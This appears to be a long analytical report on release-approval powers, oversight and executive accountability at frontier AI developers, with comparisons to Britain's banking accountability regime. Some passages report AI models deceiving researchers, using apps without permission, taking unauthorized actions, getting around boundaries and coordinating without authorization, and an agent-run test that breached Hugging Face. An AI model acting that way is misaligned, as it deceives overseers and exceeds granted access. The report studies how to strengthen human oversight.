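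Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which began on 11 July. But the test continued after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Earlier detection would have helped only if the people who received the alert had been expected to stop the test.

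Months before the attack, two employees warned senior executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, Business Standard reports. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could launch on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company takes every concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them, according to 杨.

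If the employees' account is right, their concern reached people who could act, but those people responded about the schedule and did not address the risk. An escalation path can require an executive who disagrees with a warning to explain to the board in writing why the risk is acceptable, though it cannot force the executive to agree.

OpenAI has since changed its process so that the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if nobody responds.

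OpenAI is also writing a protocol that will set triggers by severity, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. It will name the teams that must take part and clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Approving a restart deserves as much care as pausing work. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding the compromised service, and the breach of Hugging Face began four days later.

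## Who decides on deployment at frontier AI companies

OpenAI's planned protocol would clarify who may pause a test and who may restart it. Releasing a model involves more people, and company documents often describe their roles in vague terms such as "review" and "sign-off".

### Five powers that documents often blur

In a policy, "the board reviews major releases" could mean that directors give an opinion, that nothing launches without their consent, or that they read a summary a month later. It helps to distinguish five powers and to check what happens when the holder of each doesn't reply.

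| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does not reply | At the hiring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that the decision owner may ignore | The release can go ahead | The operations lead comments on the plan for the pilot |
| Recommend | Propose a decision that the decision owner must accept or reject with reasons | The decision waits | The head of evaluation objects, and Ana Ruiz needs written reasons to proceed |
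| Approve | Give the consent that a release requires | The release waits | Ruiz approves the pilot |
| Veto | Stop something that others have approved | The release goes ahead | The chief risk officer can suspend the pilot |
| Oversee | Demand information, question decisions, and change the rules or the managers | The release goes ahead | The board receives the chief executive's reasons |

A veto and a required approval can both stop a release, so people often confuse them, but they differ when a director is too busy to act. The release goes ahead if the director only has a veto, but waits if it needs the director's approval. If two people must approve a release jointly, either can block it.

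Oversight is the vaguest of the five. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, but that is a clumsy way to stop a single release. Unless a document also lets the board block a launch and requires that it receive the evidence beforehand, the board can do little more than react.

### How Anthropic approves a release

Anthropic attaches its fullest approval procedure to its Risk Reports and not to each new model. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, sets out four steps:

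1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with all these comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any plans that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

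At Anthropic, staff advise on deployment, two executives approve it, and the board and the Trust oversee the decision. Other companies could usefully copy this oversight, because a warning that the two executives rejected still reaches the directors in the staff's own words, although only after the approval. Comments from a formal outside review can come even later, since Anthropic asks those reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving the report.

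One of the advisers on the August report was an AI model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's own work. A model can search far more messages in that time than a person can, but Anthropic trained this one and chose what it could see, so its review is best treated as advice from inside the company.

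A single release can follow a shorter route. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model in October, two months after a Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" deployment decisions but also interprets the policy, and so can largely determine which decisions are relevant. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analyzed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. The policy does not require Anthropic to get the board's consent, or even to tell the board before the launch. The next Risk Report, with its staff comments and joint approval, might not appear until February.

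### When the board and the Trust must approve

Risk Reports need the two executives' approval, and the board and the Trust must also give explicit approval when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway.

For example, Anthropic might conclude that a new model makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely, but that a rival already sells an equally dangerous model. The executives would then need both bodies to agree. If Anthropic instead concluded that the model's risk was low whatever its rivals did, the executives could approve the report themselves.

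Requiring more consent makes sense for an argument that any company in a race will find tempting, but the rule leaves the most important judgment to the people it restrains. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major" role, and the two executives have the final say on the risk assessment itself. If they rate the risk lower, the decision stays with them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has rated a risk too low for this reason, and in August it raised one rating although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. A rule requiring board approval at a stated risk rating, whatever the argument for going ahead, would still be harder to avoid.

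### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the Trust as a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can choose some of its directors. Under the policy, it holds several different powers:

- It must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals.
- It must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and it can require an outside review of all or part of a report.
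- It advises on changes to the policy, which the board approves.
- It oversees the rest, with regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic added the power to require reviews, the approval of reviewers and the duty to brief the Trust. These powers give the trustees a way to check what the executives tell them. The Trust also comments publicly at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's account of progress toward its charter.

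The Trust has no general veto over releases. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous and Anthropic's case for releasing it did not depend on its rivals, they could order an outside review, object, and eventually choose different directors, but the model could launch before they finished.

### Approval for use inside the company

Companies deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.). Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

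Anthropic has a review process for this earlier decision. Anthropic describes it in the August Risk Report, as part of the assessment of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The policy itself does not list such a review. It relies on the officer's approval of relevant decisions and on later disclosure:

- If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.
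- If it deployed such a model between two Risk Reports, the second report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The second rule is a good one, since few companies would voluntarily evaluate their past decisions in public, but neither rule prevents a deployment.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers heavily use an unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work. The model is more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that it had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. A lighter review is defensible when only employees can use a model, because the company can monitor them and switch the model off, but it is harder to defend once the model is doing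 much of the engineering.

In November Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period before anyone can use a new frontier model to improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter article *AI*. Parekh also relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough to run many tests and read the results, but it would have covered at most a third of the time that staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement.

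The wait is not in version 3.4 of the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this and other new measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes the wait, the company could shorten it without the board's approval.

### How OpenAI divides the powers

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework divides the main powers among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) approves or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

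If testers find that a new model has reached the "High" level for cyberattacks, the Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report and considers whether they are right. It then judges from the Safeguards Report whether the protections reduce the risk enough and recommends, for example, a release with stricter filters. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

OpenAI's arrangement is clearer than Anthropic's because a single person or delegate decides, so nobody has to work out which of two signatures mattered. But it is also weaker, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a risk assessment. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms, so a member who often recommends against release depends for reappointment on the people who want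 to release.

The strongest check is therefore the board committee. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and one condition was that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. On paper, this veto goes further than the Trust's powers at Anthropic.

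The committee can use its veto to stop a launch only if it learns of the problem beforehand, and it relies on briefings from the executives whose decisions it might reverse. This matters most when the Safety Advisory Group recommends against a release and leadership wants to go ahead. A simple rule could require that the committee receive the group's own account of the disagreement and that the model not be released until the committee has replied.

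### Five other companies

Other developers tend to describe the approval step in a sentence or two. The table draws on Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework (February 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so later editions may assign decision-making powers differently.

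| Company | Who advises or recommends | Who approves | What the document leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case for a model that has reached a critical capability level | The "appropriate" corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate | Which body is appropriate, and who settles a disagreement between two of them |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment, with a case that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | How far down the officers may delegate |
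| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several fields as needed | A leadership team, which can also demand more tests or safeguards | Who is on the team, and whether one member can block a release |
| xAI | Risk owners, who manage particular risks | No named approver | Who makes the final decision |
| G42 | Staff who test the model and report on its safeguards | A governance board of four senior officials, including the general counsel, oversees frontier models and reviews risk assessments | Whether oversight includes the power to stop a release |

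Microsoft's document comes closest to a usable rule, because it specifies what argument the recommendation must contain and who decides on it. G42 names the positions on its governance board, so an employee with a concern knows whom to approach. Google DeepMind's wording allows it to send different models to different committees. That is convenient in a very large company, but an outsider could not tell from the wording who had approved a particular model.

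These documents do not show how the companies behave. A company may have strict habits despite a vague document, or ignore a precise one. Decisions to hold back a model offer a little evidence about practice, because in those cases somebody used one of the powers described.

### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI acted because of safety concerns from internal tests. The model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, including using apps without permission. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

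GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement was supposed to be its ability to handle tasks without human help. That makes the findings more serious than they would be for a chatbot, because users who hand over a task aren't watching when the model opens an app it has no permission to use.

The cancellation also fits OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to let behavior problems block a launch. OpenAI could probably tolerate losing the release, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. The decision would have been harder for a company with nothing new to sell.

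The press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming a person. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would belong to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a delegate. But deception is not one of the dangerous capabilities for which the framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels, so the company may have used a different procedure. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation, whether the board committee took part, or how often the model deceived anyone.

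It is also unclear which standard the model failed. If OpenAI had set a limit on deception before the tests, the cancellation shows that the limit works and will also apply to the next model. If leaders instead decided after seeing the results that they were too bad to release the model, the next model might pass with similar results. Cancelling would be a good decision in either case, but only a limit set in advance would let anyone predict the next decision.

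Canceling a launch also leaves open whether the company can keep using the model internally. OpenAI has shown that it can restrict internal use. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, after the attack on Hugging Face OpenAI quarantined the research model at the center of the incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. A complete decision record for GPT-6.1 Astra would state whether employees may still use the model, and for what.

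### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back its next model. News outlets disagreed about what the company had stopped. Fortune's headline described a paused release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Axios and the Associated Press instead described a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

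Amodei's essay supports the reports about training. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. The delay will probably mean a later release, but Amodei does not announce a hold on any finished model in the passage. "Pause" is also too broad a word for this delay, because he argues in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

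Amodei said Anthropic was delaying because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It would use the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He wrote that the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one.

Anthropic therefore based its decision on different evidence from OpenAI's. OpenAI's testers could describe how an existing model behaved, while Anthropic had no model yet and compared its existing protections with what it thought the next model would need. Stopping before a model exists is cheaper than canceling a finished one, and it avoids the pressure that builds once a company has spent heavily on training. But outsiders have a harder time checking such a decision, because there is no test result to look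 at.

The delay still meant losing ground to competitors. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Amodei writes that "we" decided and does not name anyone in the passage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve development plans that depend on a risk assessment, so both were probably involved. The policy would have allowed the delay but probably did not require it. It commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both of which concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

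- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

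Amodei describes a close race, which does not suggest the first situation, and he presents the delay as Anthropic's own initiative rather than a response to its rivals' safety. The policy also says more generally that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and that statement fits the delay better.

The largest gap in Amodei's announcement is the lack of a standard for ending the delay. The announcement gives a length of time but not the level of security or alignment that Anthropic must reach, who will judge whether it has, or what happens if it falls short in January. "At least" allows for a longer delay, but without a stated test, people tend to treat reaching the date as enough, and the team will be ready to start training by then.

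Anthropic had handled an earlier stoppage more precisely. After Claude models took unauthorized actions, it paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers safety tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. A record of the November decision could use the same idea:

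> On [date], [names] decided to delay pretraining the next model. Training may begin when the head of security confirms that the outside testers' last three attempts to copy the weights have failed, and the head of alignment confirms that the new monitoring catches at least 95% of planted misbehavior. Neither reports to the head of pretraining. If either condition is unmet on 15 January, the delay continues and the chief executive informs the board. Only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together may change these conditions, and they must publish any change.

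The figures are invented, and Anthropic might have good reasons to keep some of the real ones secret. It could still publish who decides and what happens if the work is late.

### The case for leaving the final word with the chief executive

A chief executive can see more of the factors in a release decision than anyone else in the company. The decision depends on test results, the model's security, what competitors are about to do, and whether the new model would fix a fault in the current one. A committee that meets once a month will know less about most of these and will take longer to act. Leaving the decision with one person also makes it clearer who is accountable for it.

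Executives can also delay work before any rule requires it. Anthropic delayed its training in November although no threshold required it to. An outside body with a veto might not have intervened, since there was no model or incident to object to.

A committee with a veto can also err by blocking too much. It loses no customers when it blocks a useful model, and few people will ever know what the model would have done for them, but everyone will know if it allows a dangerous one. The company may also learn to send the committee only the easy cases.

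Amodei's argument about influence also supports leaving decisions with companies that take safety seriously. He thinks Anthropic can pull the industry toward better practices, partly because recruits who choose it for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He argues that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. A veto that often made it lose the lead would weaken that influence. The argument is plausible, but Amodei benefits if people believe it, and a company could justify almost any release as a way of staying ahead.

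### The case for an independent veto

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Even a chief executive with sincere worries has investors, employees with stock, and customers waiting for the next model. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, Ortutay reports, and that makes the conflict of interest larger.

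Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the Reuters report that Parekh relays. This is at most weak evidence that investors don't punish restraint, because it covers only one morning, the essay contained several other proposals, and a six-week delay is short. Investors might react differently to an indefinite one.

According to Ortutay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. This would put a veto outside the company, where its chief executive could not overrule it. If he is right that the law should provide such a veto, a company seems to have little reason to wait for the law before giving its own board a similar power.

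The two decisions to hold back show that executives sometimes stop a launch without being forced to. But they are poor evidence of how often executives ignore good objections, because overruled testers, unlike canceled launches, usually don't make the news. The public learned that testers were overruled on the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI described its own mistake.

The case for a veto is strongest where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and weak for ordinary faults. A narrow veto would also avoid most of the objections to it. A frontier developer could write:

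> This rule applies to the internal deployment or release of any model whose risk of catastrophic harm the company rates above "low", or that the safety advisory group recommends withholding. A committee of three directors who own no shares in the company receives the evaluation report, the proposed decision and every written objection at least five working days before deployment. The company may deploy the model only after two of the three consent. If they refuse, they state in writing what evidence would change their minds, and they meet again within thirty days of receiving it. The chief executive can withdraw or restrict any model at any time without their consent.

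The last sentence still lets the chief executive stop a deployment within minutes, and removes only the power to deploy a dangerous model alone. Having to state what evidence would be enough makes it harder for a nervous committee to refuse forever. Without the second trigger, executives who control the risk rating could avoid committee review by rating a model "low".

The committee would still depend on the company for its information, and three directors could come to trust an executive they like. Its members would need the right to question testers without a manager in the room. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt such a rule with few changes. Anthropic's Trust already approves one kind of Risk Report, so the company would mainly need to require that approval in more cases. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, so OpenAI would mainly need to guarantee that the committee receives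 the evidence in time.

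## What it means for an executive to be accountable

Deciding who may approve a release does not settle what that person owes anyone afterwards. Companies often describe an executive as "accountable" for a model, but people use the word for several different things:

- Responsibility means doing the work, or otherwise contributing to the result.
- Authority means being able to decide.
- Answerability means having to explain a decision to someone who can ask questions.
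- Accountability means having to explain it to someone who can also impose consequences.
- Legal liability means that the law can make a person or company pay or face punishment.

Accountability, as Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between someone who acts and a "forum", such as a board, a court or a parliament. The forum can question the person, judge the explanation and respond. The possibility of a penalty, even if the forum never imposes one, distinguishes accountability from handing over information. A company that publishes a frank system card is therefore transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific body can question it and act on the answers.

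### One release, five holders

Each of the five can fall on a different person. On 9 April, a customer in the hiring company's pilot switched off human review, and the candidates were sent 112 rejections that no recruiter had read.

| | Who | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The engineers | They built the setting that let the customer switch off the review. |
| Authority | Ana Ruiz, head of product | She approved the pilot with that setting in place. |
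| Answerability | The operations lead | The rejected applicants can ask the operations lead what happened, but have no power over the operations lead's job. |
| Accountability | The chief executive | The board can demand an explanation and dismiss the chief executive. |
| Legal liability | The company, and perhaps the customer | An applicant would probably sue an organization rather than an employee. |

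The chief executive can question Ruiz and take away her power to approve releases, so Ruiz is accountable too, one level down. If nobody could do that, Ruiz could accept risks on other people's behalf without facing consequences herself. Anyone with authority over a decision should therefore be accountable for it, even when other people do the work.

By Rudzicz's quick test, a company that cannot put one person's name next to an important decision has a process but no accountability. Bovens's definition also requires someone who can question that person.

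### The problem of many hands

That name can be hard to find because of what *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to machine learning, building on co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper about computers. Bias in a hiring model might come from whoever chose the training data, the engineer who picked the version with the best average score, or the customer who wrote the instructions. It might also come from another company's model, which is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues consider such faults hard but not impossible to trace.

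Bovens describes four ways to assign accountability. A regulator can hold the whole company to account, which avoids having to work out who did what. It can start with the chief executive and leave each manager to question the one below. It can hold every member of a group to account for everything the group did, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is fairest but requires the most investigation.

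Thompson (2014) explains in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* why blaming the organization, or having its leader publicly "take responsibility", often disappoints. If only the organization is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused. When a leader takes responsibility, the leader typically suffers little, at least in politics, and the search for other contributors often stops. Thompson's example is the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared", which doesn't identify who failed to share it or whose job needs to change.

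Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If it excuses one person, it excuses all the others, and nobody is responsible. AI executives use a version of this excuse when they argue that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. Whether a rival would do so may affect how much risk the release adds, but it does not change who decided to release the model.

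Even a perfect investigation has limits, because the harm from a large failure can far exceed the combined mistakes of the individuals involved. Thompson therefore recommends appointing named overseers to look for defects in the organization and either correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame. Thompson admits that this involves more people, but the overseers' duties are more precise.

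### The argument for a named decision owner

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models reach the world through human decisions, such as to release a model or let an agent run.
2. If no identifiable person owns such a decision, an organization can override a warning without giving reasons.
3. A record made beforehand, with the owner's name and the objections, makes the owner answerable for overriding them.
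4. The record matters only if it can lead to consequences, such as a correction, a change in the organization or a penalty.

The first premise holds for AI agents if leaving a system switched on counts as a decision, even though agents can act for long periods without new instructions. For example, nobody directed the individual steps of the attack on Hugging Face, but people had decided to start the tests that led to it and to keep them running. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. They cite, as rough evidence, a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

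The second premise is true but incomplete, since a named executive can also ignore a warning. Warnings are easier to ignore when there is no owner, because there is nobody to ask for a reason. The third premise therefore depends on the written objection as much as on the name.

Of the premises, companies are most likely to neglect the fourth. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They want serious harm, or credible signs that the process failed, to trigger a public review of both the decision and the conditions under which the owner made it.

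The argument is sensible, but the paper has little direct evidence that such records change what executives do. It lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to outside auditors, but only as illustrations. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they disclose this.

### A test for a good answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a company's claim that someone can stop a dangerous release only if the claim includes a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has neither used nor tested its stop in this way can still meet their standard by admitting that.

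"Our leadership team has robust processes for pausing unsafe releases" fails on every point. The hiring company could write instead:

> Since 1 January, Helen Marsh, the chief risk officer, has had the power to suspend any of our products. Evaluators objected in writing to 5 of this year's 14 releases, and we changed 3 of those as a result. On 6 May an outside auditor watched us cut the chat assistant's access to applicants' files, which took nine minutes.

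Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after an objection the most informative figure. The number of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops could result from careful review or careless engineering.

### Objections to naming one person

A named executive is easy to scapegoat. After a data leak, a board could dismiss the person who signed the release and spare the managers who had cut the testing budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the record should preserve the whole chain of evidence and objections, so that a review can also find faults in the institution. This protects the executive only if the record covers earlier decisions, including the budget cut. Describing the failure narrowly, as Thompson recommends, also helps. For example, perhaps nobody is responsible for an entire oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual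 precautions when drilling the well.

Committees raise a different difficulty, because they may have no member who understands the security tests, the bias results and the law. But an owner can answer for a decision without being an expert in every part of it. Thompson argues that failing to foresee the exact mistake does not excuse executives if mistakes of that kind were likely. An executive who rewards speed, for example, should expect some staff to cut corners. Each expert could sign for one part of the evidence while the chair signs for the decision. The chair would have to show that the right experts had looked at the right questions, but would not have to repeat their work.

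Fear of blame could also make executives refuse every risk, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that judging the decision rather than the outcome reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A company could require the same record for a refusal as for an approval, including what customers lose by waiting, so that refusing is no longer the easy option.

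Sometimes the person named as accountable has no real power. A junior "model owner" might sign off every release on a date the sales director chose. A drill in which the model owner tries to halt a launch would expose this. Thompson notes that officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. The record should therefore list the available options, and if delay was not among them, whoever ruled it out should also sign.

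Finally, a record of objections can expose the people who made them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose telling the public only whether someone challenged the decision, and leaving the names with an independent supervisor. In a small team, people will probably still guess who objected. The head of evaluation, whose job includes objecting, can reduce this risk by signing concerns that junior testers raise.

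### Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

British finance has tested this idea on a large scale. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold individual executives responsible for their banks' failures. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce. According to the FCA, the regime applied to 811 banks, building societies and credit unions from March 2016, to 546 insurers from December 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms from December 2019.

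A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management post. It submits a statement of responsibilities with the application, which sets out the parts of the business the person will manage. For example, a bank's statement might make one director responsible for retail lending, including any software that decides who gets a loan. If that software broke the lending rules, the director could not easily claim that the IT department was responsible.

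The director would not automatically be guilty. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the director was responsible for that part of the business, and that the director failed to take the steps one could reasonably expect from a person in that position to prevent or stop the breach. If a test showed that the software wrongly turned down older applicants, a director who read the results, ordered a fix and had someone check it might have met this standard even if the fix later failed, while one who never responded to the warning would have a much weaker defense. This standard is close to judging the decision rather than the outcome, and a record made at the time could help either side.

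The evidence that the regime changed behavior is encouraging but limited. In December 2020 the PRA concluded that the regime had helped make senior people take greater responsibility for their actions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior. But Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered only 120 firms, less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions. Those firms were also describing their own conduct to their regulator, so the 95% figure does not measure how far their executives changed.

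Penalties for senior managers have been rare:

- City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017 and closed 35 of them. Only two people had received final notices, the documents that set out the FCA's action against them.
- The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 1 in 2024, according to figures that the FCA released late that year. It had 23 open at the time.
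- Linklaters, a law firm, estimates that the FCA is investigating the holders of about 0.02% of senior management posts, or one in 5,000.
- The PRA received 16 reports of senior managers breaching its conduct rules in about four and a half years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. It had approved about 7,850 posts.

More recent figures do not suggest a crackdown. The FCA's *Enforcement data* shows that it fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million in the year to March 2026, but some of them were not senior managers. It did not use its power that year to change a senior manager's approval without the manager's agreement.

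These low numbers could mean that executives behave well because they fear an investigation, or that they have little to fear. The figures don't show which, and the regime now covers so much of British finance that few similar firms remain outside it for comparison. Under Bovens's definition, the possibility of a penalty is enough for accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more skeptical of unused powers, and point to Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 although the Swiss regulator had broad powers and had expressed concerns for years.

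An investigation can also hurt people even if it ends without a penalty. City AM quotes a critic who says long investigations can endanger careers without evidence of wrongdoing. A company that reviews its own executives should therefore set a deadline for each review.

Britain is now simplifying the regime. Firms must certify that the holders of certain posts below senior management are fit for the job, and one change should reduce the number of these posts by about 15%, according to Mondaq's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability*. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a bill to remove some of the more prescriptive requirements was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July 2026.

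The regime shows that thousands of firms can name an owner for each important part of their business. It is much weaker evidence that naming an owner improves decisions. An AI company could copy the statements of responsibilities, but it would have no financial regulator to enforce them. Unless the law provides another body to hold executives to account, the company's board would have to question them and be willing to penalize even those it likes.

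### A release approved over an objection

Suppose the new filter on the hiring company's chat assistant has passed its test, but the evaluators want a tougher one before the full release. The company could not undo a leak of applicants' data, so the decision goes to the chief executive, Daniel Osei, instead of Ruiz. His decision record could fit on one page:

| Decision record 15 | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 1.2 of the chat assistant to one customer, with about 2,000 applicants, from 14 May to 13 July. The assistant can read interview times and contact details, but no health or disability records. |
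| Owner | Daniel Osei, chief executive. Section 5 of the evaluation policy gives him every release whose harm we could not undo. |
| Time of decision | 11 May, 16:00. The release starts on 14 May at 9:00. |
| Request | Ana Ruiz, head of product, asked to release the assistant to every customer. |
| Evidence | Evaluation report 22 found no leaks in 10,000 attempts (95% upper bound: 0.04%; our limit: 0.05%). A language model wrote all the attempts. Helen Marsh, chief risk officer, lifted the hold on 7 May. |
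| Objection | Priya Nair, acting head of evaluation, 8 May: "Skilled people often find leaks that automatic tests miss. We should pay outside testers to attack the assistant for two weeks before any applicant uses it." |
| Options | Release to every customer; release to one; wait for the outside testers; keep the current version, which cannot read files. |
| Answer to the objection | "Nair is right that our test may have missed leaks. I have cut the release to one customer, and outside testers start tomorrow. I am not waiting for their results, because 31 of this customer's applicants missed interviews in April when they could not find out the time." |
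| Residual risk | A leak could tell an applicant's current employer that the applicant is looking for another job. We do not know how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Risk owner: the operations lead. |
| Stop | One confirmed leak ends the assistant's access to files. The operations lead or any evaluator can cut it off without asking. The drill on 6 May took nine minutes. |
| Restart | Only Helen Marsh can restore access, after a new test. |
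| Expiry | Access to files ends on 13 July unless Osei signs a new record. |
| Review | The board questions Osei and Nair separately on 18 June, or within five working days of a leak. It can end the release, cut Osei's bonus or take away his power to overrule the evaluators. |
| Signatures | Daniel Osei. Priya Nair, who confirms that the record gives her objection in full and that she still objects. |

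## What the law requires AI developers to write down

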